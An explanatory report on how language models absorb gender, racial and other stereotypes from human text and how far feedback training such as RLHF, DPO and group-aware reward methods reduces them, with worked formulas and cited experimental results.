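# Human feedback and model bias: correcting what language models learn from human text

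## Learning from human text and from human judgement

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly estimating which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models learn from enormous quantities of text, mostly written by people, including web pages, books, news stories, encyclopedia entries and forum arguments. The text contains much of what people know as well as their prejudices, and a model trained on it tends to pick up both. Developers therefore train the model further on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make it treat people fairly whatever their race, sex or religion. A growing number of experiments and audits test how far this further training corrects the prejudices the model learned earlier.

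### How a regularity becomes a stereotype

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. A training program shows the model the beginning of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every "token", which can be part of a word) that might come next. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word the human writer used slightly more probable in that context. After training on a few trillion words, the model can continue almost any text plausibly and is called a base model.

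In the unfinished sentence "The nurse went home because", the next word may well be a pronoun, and either "she" or "he" would be grammatical. But if most of the nurses in the training text are women, "she" was usually the right guess, so the model gives it a higher probability. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) uses this sentence to explain the effect, with made-up probabilities for "she" of 0.80 after a nurse and 0.15 after a doctor. This is sensible when predicting existing text, but it becomes a stereotype once people use the model to write something new, because the model then applies the pattern in its training text to nurses in general.

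Real measurements can be milder than the illustration. Pelossi and colleagues gave a small open model, Apertus-8B-Base, the opening "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a", and compared each profession's probability after women's and men's names. "Lawyer" split almost evenly, while "doctor" favoured men 59 to 41 and "teacher" favoured women 60 to 40. Older models showed stronger bias. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, tested 388 occupations with the opening "The {occupation} was a" and found that 83% were more likely to be followed by a male word than a female one. The exceptions included midwives, nurses, receptionists and housekeepers.

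*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) examined whether these leanings come from the training text, which was possible because the Allen Institute for AI published both its OLMo model and the text it was trained on. The study sampled 100,000 documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 occupations leaned female in the text. The base model's own writing closely followed those proportions, but mentioned women slightly less often. This is a correlation across occupations. Nobody altered the text and retrained the model to see what would change, but the evidence is about as direct as it could be without that experiment.

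Models can also exaggerate a tendency when they generate text. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four commercial models for more than 1.5 million profiles of workers in 41 American occupations. With two of the models, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, every profile for the typical occupation had the same gender. If a model picks the most likely gender on each request, an occupation that is 70% male will appear as 100% male in its profiles. Pretraining cannot be the whole explanation, since these models had also gone through later training. In 27 of 164 combinations of occupation and model, the dominant gender in the profiles was the opposite of the real one.

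Early models also produced toxic text, a more obvious problem than pronouns. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) took 100,000 sentences from the web, cut each in half, and had five models of the time continue the first half. They scored the results with Perspective API, a commercial detector of rude and hateful comments. Even when the opening was harmless, the chance that a model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts was between 44% and 60%. Gehman and colleagues acknowledge that such detectors overestimate toxicity in sentences like "I'm a gay man" and in African American English (AAE), a dialect with its own regular grammar that many Black Americans speak. The result describes older models, but it showed that a model can reproduce toxic language from its training text even when the prompt is harmless.

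### From base model to assistant

A base model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, answers in two sentences and stops. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

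The classic recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, whose work fed three steps:

1. Imitation. The contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and GPT-3 trained on these answers with the same next-word method as before. This set had about 13,000 requests.
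2. Comparison. The contractors now acted as raters: they read several of the model's answers to the same request and ranked them. From these rankings, on 33,000 requests, OpenAI trained a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score and so stands in for the raters.
3. Reinforcement learning. The main model wrote answers to 31,000 requests, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the main model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

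Steps 2 and 3 are the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method uses comparisons because it is often easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. A penalty in the training formula keeps the model close to its starting point, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on.

In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed that developers can train a model on human preferences without a separate reward model. For each pair of answers, direct preference optimization (DPO) adjusts the main model to raise the probability of the answer the rater preferred and lower that of the other. The adjustment is larger when the model's implicit ranking puts the pair in the wrong order. DPO usually uses a fixed collection of pairs, whereas in RLHF the model keeps producing new answers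 to be scored. This report uses "feedback training" to refer to both methods.

Current recipes have more steps. According to Lambert, by 2026 leading models go through many rounds of post-training, including reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the answer, and some developers train several specialist models and then combine them. Other AI models also now do much of the judging, at less than a cent per comparison, while a human comparison costs a dollar or more. People are still involved, though sometimes indirectly. In Anthropic's "constitutional AI", for instance, people write the principles and a model applies them. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI comparisons are consistent but have biases that can carry over into the trained model.

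### One correction, from click to model

Suppose a user writes that their daughter Lisa has just finished an engineering degree, and asks what jobs she might enjoy. The model produces two answers. Answer A suggests school teaching or office administration, "where she can work with people". Answer B suggests jobs in structural design and energy. A rater reads both, finds A stereotyped, and chooses B.

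A rater's click records the request, the preferred answer and the rejected one, but usually no reason. RLHF trains a reward model on many thousands of these records. If the model scores the rejected answer above the preferred one, the training program adjusts it to narrow or reverse the gap. Since the record does not mention stereotypes, the model has to learn from the whole collection what the preferred answers have in common. It may learn to prefer answers that do not steer women away from technical work. It may also learn something simpler, such as a preference for answers that sound encouraging or are longer. A preference for length is a known side effect of RLHF.

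The rater takes no part in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The main model receives a new request, perhaps about a nephew who wants to be a nurse, and writes an answer. The reward model scores it, and the program slightly changes the main model's internal numbers so that words from a high-scoring answer become more probable in similar contexts. The rater's objection to A has then affected a conversation the rater never saw, but only as far as the reward model generalised it correctly. DPO uses no separate reward model. The program makes B more likely and A less likely, and any generalisation happens inside the main model.

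*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) addresses the difficulty that arises when every answer a model produces is stereotyped. It uses a form of reinforcement learning that generates four answers per request and compares each with the average of the four, so the least biased answer still earns a positive signal. In the paper's bias tests with a small model, this method beat both DPO and an older reinforcement-learning method. Three commercial AI models, not human raters, supplied the labels for the reward model.

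Nobody can trace the effect of a single rater's click in a finished model, but researchers can measure the effect of a whole training stage if the developer releases the model after each one. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, had four successive versions of OLMo 3 write short life stories of workers whose gender the prompt did not specify. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.3 times as high after imitation training, 2.8 times after DPO and 3.1 times after a last stage of reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so the ranking of the later stages is less certain than the difference from the base model. Still, most of the shift appeared before any training on comparisons of answers, which is a reason not to attribute all the effects of post-training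 to raters' choices. Training made female characters more common across occupations but did little to change stereotypes about who does which job, as carpenters remained overwhelmingly male and secretaries overwhelmingly female.

### What "bias" refers to

In anti-discrimination law, a protected group is a set of people who share a characteristic, such as race, sex, religion or disability, on which discrimination is unlawful. Researchers use "bias" for at least three different things that can happen to members of such a group.

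- Stereotyped description. The model depicts the group in a narrow or demeaning way. When van der Linden and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 2.5 for profiles of housekeepers, 99.9% came out Hispanic.
- Worse service. The model helps some of its users less well than others, for example by giving a woman weaker advice on negotiating her salary than it gives a man.
- Unequal decisions. Somebody uses the model to judge other people, say by screening job applications, and it marks down members of one group.

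Thaler and colleagues follow a common scheme that puts the first kind of bias under "representation" and puts both unequal resources and poorer performance for some groups under "allocation". Separating service from decisions is more useful here because they harm different people. A user who gets bad advice can push back in the conversation, while a job applicant may never learn that a model was involved. Progress on one kind of bias is also weak evidence about another, since a model can write faultlessly about women engineers and still rank their applications too low.

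Bias can also be overt, appearing when the text names a group, or covert, appearing when the text only hints at one. Pelossi and colleagues tested for overt bias by having GPT-2 XL, an old model without feedback training, complete the phrase "The [nationality] person was known for". With "Yemeni" in the gap, one continuation was "his extreme religious views". The best-known example of covert bias involves dialect. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that features of African American English (AAE) were enough to trigger negative stereotypes about a speaker, without any mention of race.

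Other indirect tests can also reveal bias. *What's Not Said Still Hurts* (2025) replaces the name of a group with a description of it in a realistic scenario, and *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) adapts a psychological test that measures how strongly people associate pairs of concepts. The difference between overt and indirect bias matters for feedback training because a rater can easily spot an insult to a named group, but a slightly less friendly answer to someone who writes in dialect looks unremarkable unless the rater also sees the answer to the same question in standard English.

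### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

People who agree that a model should be fair may still disagree about whether that means equal treatment or equal outcomes. Equal treatment means that the model handles two individuals alike if they differ only in their group. Researchers test for this with a paired audit, in which they change the group signal, such as the name on a CV, leave everything else identical, and compare the decisions. Equal outcomes means that the groups get similar results overall.

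Equal treatment and equal outcomes can conflict. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job that requires a certificate, which 60 of the men and 40 of the women hold. A model that applies the requirement identically passes 60 men and 40 women, so the treatment is equal but the outcome is not. To pass 50 of each, it would have to pass ten women without the certificate and reject ten men who have it. Some people would defend that as a remedy for whatever kept the women from getting certificates. By the standard of equal treatment, it is an over-correction because it favours the group it was meant to protect.

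The same ambiguity affects descriptions, since a model's imaginary chefs could be expected to match the actual workforce or to be half women. Women make up 23% of American chefs, but they made up between 59% and 100% of the chefs in the profiles that van der Linden and colleagues collected, depending on the model. The lowest figure is fairly close to an even split but far from the workforce share, and the highest is far from both. Gadhia and colleagues compare their results with the same kind of labour statistics, but treat them as a reference point rather than a target. Neither comparison shows how a model would treat a man and a woman who apply for the same kitchen job.

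Filtering prejudice out of the pretraining text could leave a model ignorant of it, which developers do not want either. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A model should know about the misconception so that it can recognise and correct it, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Stereotypes pose the same problem with higher stakes. Developers want a model to learn the knowledge in human text without copying the behaviour that comes with it. To separate the two, they rely on more human judgement, from people who may share the prejudices they are supposed to correct.

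## What the mathematics of preference training predicts

Two formulas describe what feedback training should do to a model under ideal conditions. One converts raters' choices into scores, and the other converts the scores into a changed model. Together they predict how much less often the model will produce a stereotype, given how often it did so before training and how raters reacted to the stereotype.

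### From choices to scores

Raters choose between answers and do not usually give scores, so developers need a rule that connects the two. The most common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Here x is the request, A and B are two answers to it, and r(x, A) is the score of answer A. exp(…) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in the brackets. P(A beats B) is the chance that a rater prefers A. It depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding five points to both doesn't change it. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores 1 point higher, it is 73%, and if A scores 2 points higher, it is 88%.

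Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If A wins 88% of many comparisons with B, the best-fitting gap between their scores is the natural logarithm of 0.88/0.12, or about 2.

### From scores to a changed model

Reinforcement learning then searches for the model with the highest average score, after subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a number β (beta) multiplied by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. This problem has an exact solution, from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO:

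p₁(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

In this formula, p₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y to request x, and p₁(y | x) is the same probability after training. The score r(x, y) comes from the reward model. A small β means a weak penalty, so the scores have more influence. Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. The starting model has normally already had imitation training, but the example below uses a base model for simplicity.

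The formula also applies to DPO. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it to show that an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of p₁/p₀, plus a term that is the same for every answer to that request. This term cancels in the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only the differences between scores. DPO therefore needs no separate reward model, and in theory it produces the same model as RLHF.

Suppose that when the parent asks about jobs for a daughter with an engineering degree, the base model gives the stereotyped answer (school teaching or office work) 70% of the time and a fair answer 30% of the time. The odds of the stereotype are then 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. Dividing the formula for the stereotyped answer by the formula for the fair one cancels Z(x) and shows that training multiplies these odds by exp(−gap/β), where the gap is the fair answer's score minus the stereotyped answer's score.

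If the gap is 2 and β is 1, the multiplier is exp(−2), or 0.135. The new odds are 0.316, so the stereotype's share falls from 70% to about 24%. If β is 0.5, the multiplier is exp(−4) and the share falls to about 4%. But if raters see nothing wrong with the stereotyped answer, they choose at random and the gap is 0. The multiplier is then 1, and the share stays at 70% for any β.

On this account, feedback training reweights what the starting model already does. It does not erase the pattern that produced the stereotype or change anything that raters fail to notice. However, the formula treats each request separately, whereas a real model uses the same internal numbers for every request. A correction learned on questions about daughters may therefore carry over to questions about nephews, or to other groups entirely, but the mathematics does not determine how far.

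The experimental results are mixed. In *BiasFreeBench*, Xu, He and colleagues (2025) trained small models with DPO on pairs of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped continuations, sometimes using only one kind of bias. They then tested the models on BBQ, a benchmark of questions about short scenarios, using only the ambiguous scenarios, which do not give enough information to answer the question. In one, a person who jogs and a person who uses a wheelchair share an office, and the question is which of them is productive. Training on gender bias alone worked about as well as training on all kinds of bias for Llama-3.1-8B, but almost every training run made the results worse for Qwen2.5-7B.

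The gains on Llama were also modest. Training on all kinds of bias raised the share of answers without a stereotype from 52.4% to 58.6%, while choosing between the two people at random would score 50%. A model that always favoured the wheelchair user would get a perfect score, so the measure cannot distinguish fairness from over-correction. *Debias It Yourself* (2026) criticises the field more broadly because researchers typically tune a method to one benchmark or one social dimension, and the improvement often shows up mainly on that benchmark. Covert bias is a harder test of generalisation, since raters who don't notice it leave a gap of 0.

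### Averaging over raters

So far the example has assumed that raters agree. Suppose instead that 10% of them always reject the stereotyped answer, while the other 90% do not notice the stereotype and choose at random. The fair answer wins all of the first group's comparisons and half of the second group's, or 55% overall. The best-fitting gap is the logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or 0.20. With β at 1, the stereotype's share falls only from 70% to about 66%.

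The result can be worse if the majority even mildly prefers the stereotyped answer. If the 90% choose it 60% of the time, perhaps because it sounds warmer, the fair answer wins 46% of comparisons and training makes the stereotype more common.

| How raters behave | Fair answer wins | Gap | Stereotype's share, β = 1 | Stereotype's share, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most notice the stereotype | 88% | 2 | 24% | 4% |
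| 10% always reject it, the rest choose at random | 55% | 0.20 | 66% | 61% |
| Nobody notices it | 50% | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 10% always reject it, the rest lean 60–40 towards it | 46% | −0.16 | 73% | 76% |

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a general version of this. When raters differ in ways that the reward model's inputs don't capture, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives. It measures how often raters prefer an answer but not how strongly.

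Their example is a hypothetical chatbot that advises American high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a federal grant for low-income students. Training on users' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but hurts the students who need the grant to afford college.

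Anonymous comparisons of two answers do not show whether people disagree. A 55% win rate could come from a small group with a firm objection or from a whole population with a faint preference, and the data would look identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of possible scores for each answer, so that a wide range can flag hidden disagreement. However, the model could not distinguish between these two cases because their data are the same.

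A smaller β would compensate for a weak signal. With β at 0.1, which some bias experiments use, a gap of 0.20 brings the stereotype down to 24%, just as a gap of 2 does with β at 1. But β applies to every preference the reward model has picked up. If raters also choose the longer answer 55% of the time, lowering β magnifies that preference by the same factor. Averaging is therefore mainly a problem of relative strength, because a firm objection from a few people ends up no stronger than a trivial preference shared by many.

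In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in a reward model. They had GPT-4 play two groups of raters with different tastes and varied the sizes of the groups. When the groups were the same size, the reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 70% of the time. When the other group was twice as large, that accuracy fell to 49%. At ten to one it was 42%, which means the reward model predicted the opposite of what the minority wanted more often than not. Accuracy for the majority rose from 67% to 72%.

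### A separate reward for each group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each group of raters instead of averaging across them. The data must show which comparisons came from the same person, but the groups don't have to be identified in advance. The program assigns each rater to the reward model that best explains their choices, retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In each round of reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the main model to raise that score. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which judges a society by how its worst-off members fare.

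In the worked example, the program would separate the 10% who object from the 90% who choose at random. Because the objectors always reject the stereotype, the gap in their reward model would grow without limit, so suppose that its training stops at a gap of 2. The majority is indifferent, so the objectors are the worst-off group whenever the stereotype appears, and training follows only their scores. The share falls to 24% instead of 66%, without making anyone else worse off.

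That calculation assumes a common zero point for the two groups' scores. The Bradley-Terry model fixes only the gaps between scores within each group, so without a common zero point it is meaningless to say which group has the lowest score. The example sets the fair answer at 0 for both groups. Another choice could make the indifferent majority look worst off, and training would then leave the stereotype in place. The method would also give a small group of raters who like the stereotype the same protection as a small group who object to it.

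Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on Tulu2-7B, an open model, with three pairs of simulated groups. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, judging by each group's taste. For the second group in each pair, it preferred the answers of the model trained with MaxMin-RLHF 60%, 56% and 56% of the time. When the model was trained with a single reward model and that group was outnumbered ten to one, the figures were 45%, 46% and 45%. However, the MaxMin reward models were trained on equal numbers of raters from each group, so it is fairer to compare them with a single reward model trained on the same equal mix, which gave 52%, 54% and 53%. The test used only 50 requests, so differences of that size are weak evidence.

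MaxMin-RLHF struggles with very small minorities, because a reward model trained on a small group has few comparisons to learn from and makes large errors. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) therefore splits the reward model into two parts. One part learns from everybody's comparisons to pick out features of an answer that raters may care about. The other part gives each group its own weights for those features. In the paper's analysis, the upper bound on the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the total number of comparisons, whereas in MaxMin-RLHF it shrinks with the square root of the number from that group. For a group that supplies 10% of the data, the new bound is roughly a third of the old one, other things being equal.

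The researchers compared the methods on film reviews and school mathematics, with minorities from 1% to 20%. In the mathematics task, the majority mostly wanted short answers, and the minority mostly wanted answers that teach by asking questions. A model trained on the minority's true preferences scored 0.41 by the minority's standards. With a 5% minority, SharedRep-RLHF scored 0.29 and MaxMin-RLHF 0.14. With a 10% minority, they scored 0.29 and 0.19. But MaxMin-RLHF did better with larger minorities, scoring 0.32 against 0.28 at 15% and 0.30 against 0.27 at 20%. On film reviews, SharedRep-RLHF led at every minority size tested.

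The worked example has a 10% minority, which is in the range where sharing helped. But sharing can only help with features that the majority's choices reveal. Raters who choose at random between a stereotyped and a fair answer provide no information about what makes an answer stereotyped, so the objectors' reward model would still have to learn that from the objectors' own few comparisons. All of these experiments tested tastes such as brevity and cheerfulness, not stereotypes, and the preferences came from computer programs rather than real people.

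### Constraints on the reward model

Another approach keeps a single reward model but requires it to serve different groups equally well. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) attaches a group label to each comparison, which can describe the user or the people the request is about. In the simplest version, called demographic parity, the program averages, for each group, the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. If the averages differ by more than a set tolerance, the program adds a penalty and increases its weight for as long as the violation lasts. A second version compares the groups separately for pairs that the reward model ranks correctly and incorrectly. A third compares them within categories that may legitimately matter, such as age in an educational chatbot.

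Demographic parity does badly on the worked example if the two groups are the 10% of raters who object and the 90% who choose at random. The ordinary reward model gives the fair answer a 55% chance of winning, so its average is 55% for the objectors and 50% for the others, who choose each answer half the time. No reward model can do better than 50% on random choices, so the only way to equalise the averages is to bring the objectors down to 50%. That means a gap of 0, which puts the stereotype back at 70%. With a tolerance above five percentage points, the constraint would change nothing. Demographic parity is better suited to cases where both groups have clear preferences and the reward model has learned one group's better than the other's.

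The reported results are nevertheless encouraging. Choi and colleagues trained reward models on PRISM, a collection of human comparisons with demographic information, and used them to pick answers to BBQ questions. On ambiguous questions, a demographic parity constraint reduced the bias score of Google's Gemma-2-2B from 14.7 to 6.8, where 0 means no lean in either direction, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. The bias scores of two other small models fell from 11.9 to 9.2 and from 11.4 to 9.1. The baseline was the original language model rather than a reward model trained on the same comparisons without the constraint, so some of the improvement may come from ordinary preference training.

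These tests also used the reward model to choose among answers, without retraining the language model. In a second test, the main model wrote ten answers to each prompt and the reward model picked one. Picking this way only requires the scores to be in the right order. In the worked example, even a gap of 0.20 would be enough to avoid the stereotype unless all ten answers contained it, which would happen about 3% of the time. With the same scores and β at 1, reinforcement learning would still leave the stereotype in 66% of answers. Choi and colleagues prove that a fairer reward model leads to a trained model that is at least as fair, apart from a small margin of error, but results from picking the best answer do not show how large the effect of training would be.

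### Comparing several answers at once

BiasGRPO, a method from Reddy and colleagues, subtracts the average score of a group of four answers from each answer's score, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Training makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose that three of the four answers are stereotyped and one is fair. Because of the division, the fair answer's adjusted score is +1.7 and each stereotyped answer's is −0.6, whether the original gap was 2 or 0.20. A weak but consistent preference therefore pushes the model as strongly as a clear one, which partly offsets the averaging of raters. The division magnifies a weak preference for the stereotype in the same way. If the gap is exactly 0, all four scores are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

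The method also needs some variety among the answers in a group. If the model gives the stereotyped answer 70% of the time, all the answers will be of one kind in 58% of groups of two, 25% of groups of four, and 6% of groups of eight. Real answers vary by degrees, so these numbers are only a guide, but they fit what Reddy and colleagues found when they changed the group size. Their main test model was Phi-2, a small Microsoft model without feedback training. Before training, it correctly replied that the answer was unknown to 27.5% of ambiguous BBQ questions. This rose to 27.8% after training with groups of two, 31.2% with groups of four, and 37.8% with groups of eight.

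With the standard setting of four answers, BiasGRPO reached 31.2%, compared with 28.2% for DPO and 30.0% for an older reinforcement-learning method. Its lead was clearer on toxic language. BiasGRPO lowered the average toxicity score on BOLD, a set of prompts about different social groups, from 0.029 to 0.014, while DPO lowered it to 0.022. BiasGRPO did not reduce the model's score on a test of factual knowledge.

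The trained model still answered more than two-thirds of the BBQ questions wrongly, although some of the sentences used to train its reward model came from BBQ. When Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.2, toxicity fell again, but BBQ accuracy also fell, from 48.7% to 47.2%. They suspect that the training data contained too few BBQ-type questions. If so, the correction did not generalise from one kind of biased answer to another within the same small model.

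### When the model rarely gives the desired answer

A reweighting method has little to reinforce when the starting model almost never produces the answer developers want. Mahesh (2025) tested such a case in *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models*, asking models to complete sentences like "The nurse was" with at least one word for assertiveness, such as "ambitious", and at least one for warmth, such as "caring". The aim was to stop models from describing nurses only as kind and engineers only as driven. Without training for the task, three commercial-scale models never combined the two kinds of words in 100 attempts each.

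Mahesh then trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B to imitate 750 sentences that contained both kinds of words, and another with DPO on 750 pairs in which only the preferred sentence had both. After imitation training, 99.9% of the model's sentences met the requirement. After DPO, about 4.5% did, and 66% contained neither kind of word.

According to Mahesh, the reason is that a comparison can show only that one sentence is better than another, not that a sentence must have both properties. An example, by contrast, shows the model exactly what to write. Mahesh concludes that all methods based on pairwise preferences share this limit.

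The reweighting formula does not support such a strong conclusion. A reward model can give a high score only to sentences with both kinds of words. Suppose the starting model writes such a balanced sentence once in 1,000 attempts. With β at 0.1, the value Mahesh used, a reward gap of 0.7 between it and other sentences would raise that share to about 52%. Raters would need to prefer the balanced sentence only two times in three to produce that gap. The failure therefore has more to do with how DPO training proceeds in practice than with what raters can express through preferences.

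In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) describe one way this can happen. DPO widens the difference between the preferred and the rejected answer, but both can become less likely as long as the rejected one falls faster. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be worse than either. In one experiment, they used DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse dangerous requests more often, and its refusal rate fell from 74% to 33%. The effect was strongest when the model's internal representations of the two answers were similar, and removing such pairs from the training data prevented the fall.

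Mahesh's pairs look vulnerable to this problem. For example, one preferred completion begins "ambitious and caring" and its rejected partner begins "ambitious and driven". A large share of sentences contained neither kind of word, which would also fit because it suggests that probability moved to answers outside the pairs. But Mahesh did not measure the probabilities of the preferred sentences, so this explanation is plausible but not established. The comparison was also uneven in its learning rates. Imitation training used a rate four times as high, so each step changed the model more.

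DPO did better than imitation in most of the tests by Xu and colleagues, including on Llama-3.1-8B, where imitation left the BBQ score at 52.1% and DPO raised it to 58.6%. In those tests the model only had to choose between answers it could already give easily. Imitation was much more effective when the model had to write a kind of sentence it almost never produced. Rafailov and colleagues recommend training the model to imitate the preferred answers before starting DPO if it has not already learned from similar ones. Mahesh started both methods from the same general-purpose assistant, so the experiment did not test them in sequence, which is how developers normally use them.

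## Before and after feedback training: direct questions and indirect tests

If feedback training changes only what raters notice, it should reduce overt bias and leave covert bias roughly unchanged. Researchers have tested this by comparing models before and after training, using direct questions to measure overt bias and indirect tests to measure covert bias.

### The first benchmark results

The earliest results showed no clear improvement even in overt bias. In 2022, OpenAI tested InstructGPT on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks made up of pairs of nearly identical sentences. In one Winogender example, a nurse tells a patient that "her" or "his" shift is about to end. OpenAI compared the probabilities the model gave the two sentences and counted an even split as unbiased. By this measure, InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3, and asking it to be respectful made its result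 worse.

OpenAI measured bias by the entropy of each split, which is 1 bit for an even split and 0.47 bits for a 90–10 split, whichever sentence gets the 90%. A model that strongly prefers "his" for the nurse therefore looks as biased as one that prefers "her" equally strongly. Long feedback training also tends to make models more certain of their answers in general, so a fall in entropy may have little to do with prejudice.

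When InstructGPT continued openings from RealToxicityPrompts, it was less toxic than GPT-3 if the prompt asked for respectful text. Without that request, the two were about equally toxic, and if the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic. Feedback had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones, because OpenAI gave priority to helpfulness during training.

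DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, from the same year, had more specific training against prejudice. One of its rules banned stereotypes and harmful generalisations about groups. Raters tried to make the chatbot break individual rules, and their judgements trained a reward model to detect violations. Yet *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) found that measured bias rose after reinforcement learning. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer follows the stereotype, the score rose from 0.06 to 0.10 on Winogender and from 0.05 to 0.10 on the ambiguous questions in BBQ, with increases in 10 of BBQ's 11 categories.

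The way BBQ calculates this score explains part of the increase. The score is the share of ambiguous questions on which the model picks the stereotyped person, minus the share on which it picks the other person. A model that always abstains, which is the correct response, scores 0. If a model abstains on 80 of 100 questions, follows the stereotype on 15 and goes against it on 5, its score is 0.10. If training reduces its abstentions to 60 and it still favours the stereotype three to one, it follows the stereotype on 30 questions and goes against it on 10. Its score doubles to 0.20, although it is no more likely to follow the stereotype when it answers.

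Something similar seems to have happened to Sparrow. The DeepMind researchers attribute much of the rise in its measured bias to the model abstaining less often and tending to choose the stereotype when it did answer. Raters who reward definite answers could therefore increase measured bias even if they never prefer a stereotyped answer to a fair one.

Sparrow's rule also didn't cover bias that shows up only across many answers. A rater can reject the statement that women make bad scientists, but if a chatbot rarely mentions women when users ask about notable scientists, no single answer breaks the rule. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* calls this kind of bias a distributional harm. Raters who judge one conversation at a time have almost no chance of noticing it.

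### Asking a model to be unbiased

If feedback training mainly teaches a model to follow instructions, one could simply instruct it to be fair. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues tried this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2023), using Anthropic models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They also saved each model at several points between 50 and 1,000 steps of feedback training.

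One of their BBQ questions describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber outside a Walmart, and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The researchers asked such questions in three ways. The first version was the question alone, the second added a request to avoid bias and stereotypes, and the third also had the model write out how it might avoid stereotyping before it answered.

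With the plain question, models below 22 billion parameters had bias scores near 0, while the scores of larger models rose to about 0.20. The request also worked much better on the larger models. At 175 billion parameters, it cut the bias score by about 43% on its own and by about 84% when combined with written reasoning. *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) reported the same ability in smaller models, so 22 billion is probably not a firm threshold.

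The request did not define bias or stereotypes, so the model had to rely on what it had learned about them from human text. That text contains prejudice but also many examples of people recognising and criticising it. This is some evidence that a model needs to know about prejudice to avoid it.

More feedback training lowered the BBQ score for all three versions of the question, the opposite of what happened with Sparrow. The two experiments used different models, feedback data and comparisons. DeepMind compared Sparrow with a base model that was only prompted to act as a chatbot, whereas Ganguli and colleagues compared earlier and later points in the same training run. Together, the results show that the effect of feedback on a benchmark score depends on the details of the training, even when the developer wants a harmless model.

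The remaining bias was strongest for age, disability, nationality, physical appearance, religion and social class, and relatively weak for race, gender identity and sexual orientation. Ganguli and colleagues suspect that raters tried to provoke the model more often on race, gender and sexuality, and so corrected it more on those topics. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the idea that feedback training reduces the biases raters look for.

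On Winogender, without instructions, the largest model's use of female pronouns had a correlation of about 0.6 with the real share of women in each occupation. When the researchers asked the model to avoid stereotypes and had it write out its reasoning, the correlation fell close to 0, mostly because the model switched to "their". When they gave it the real percentages and asked it to match them, the correlation rose close to 1. The amount of feedback training made no clear difference to any of these results.

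Asking for unbiased answers had a less predictable effect on decisions. Ganguli and colleagues used records of American law students from the 1990s and asked the model whether a professor should admit each student to a popular course, changing only whether the description said "Black" or "white". In one version, the prompt asked for a recommendation that was in no way based on race or gender. After 50 steps of feedback training, the largest model was still about 15 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white student. At around 600 steps it treated them equally, and by 1,000 steps it was about 10 points more likely to admit the Black student.

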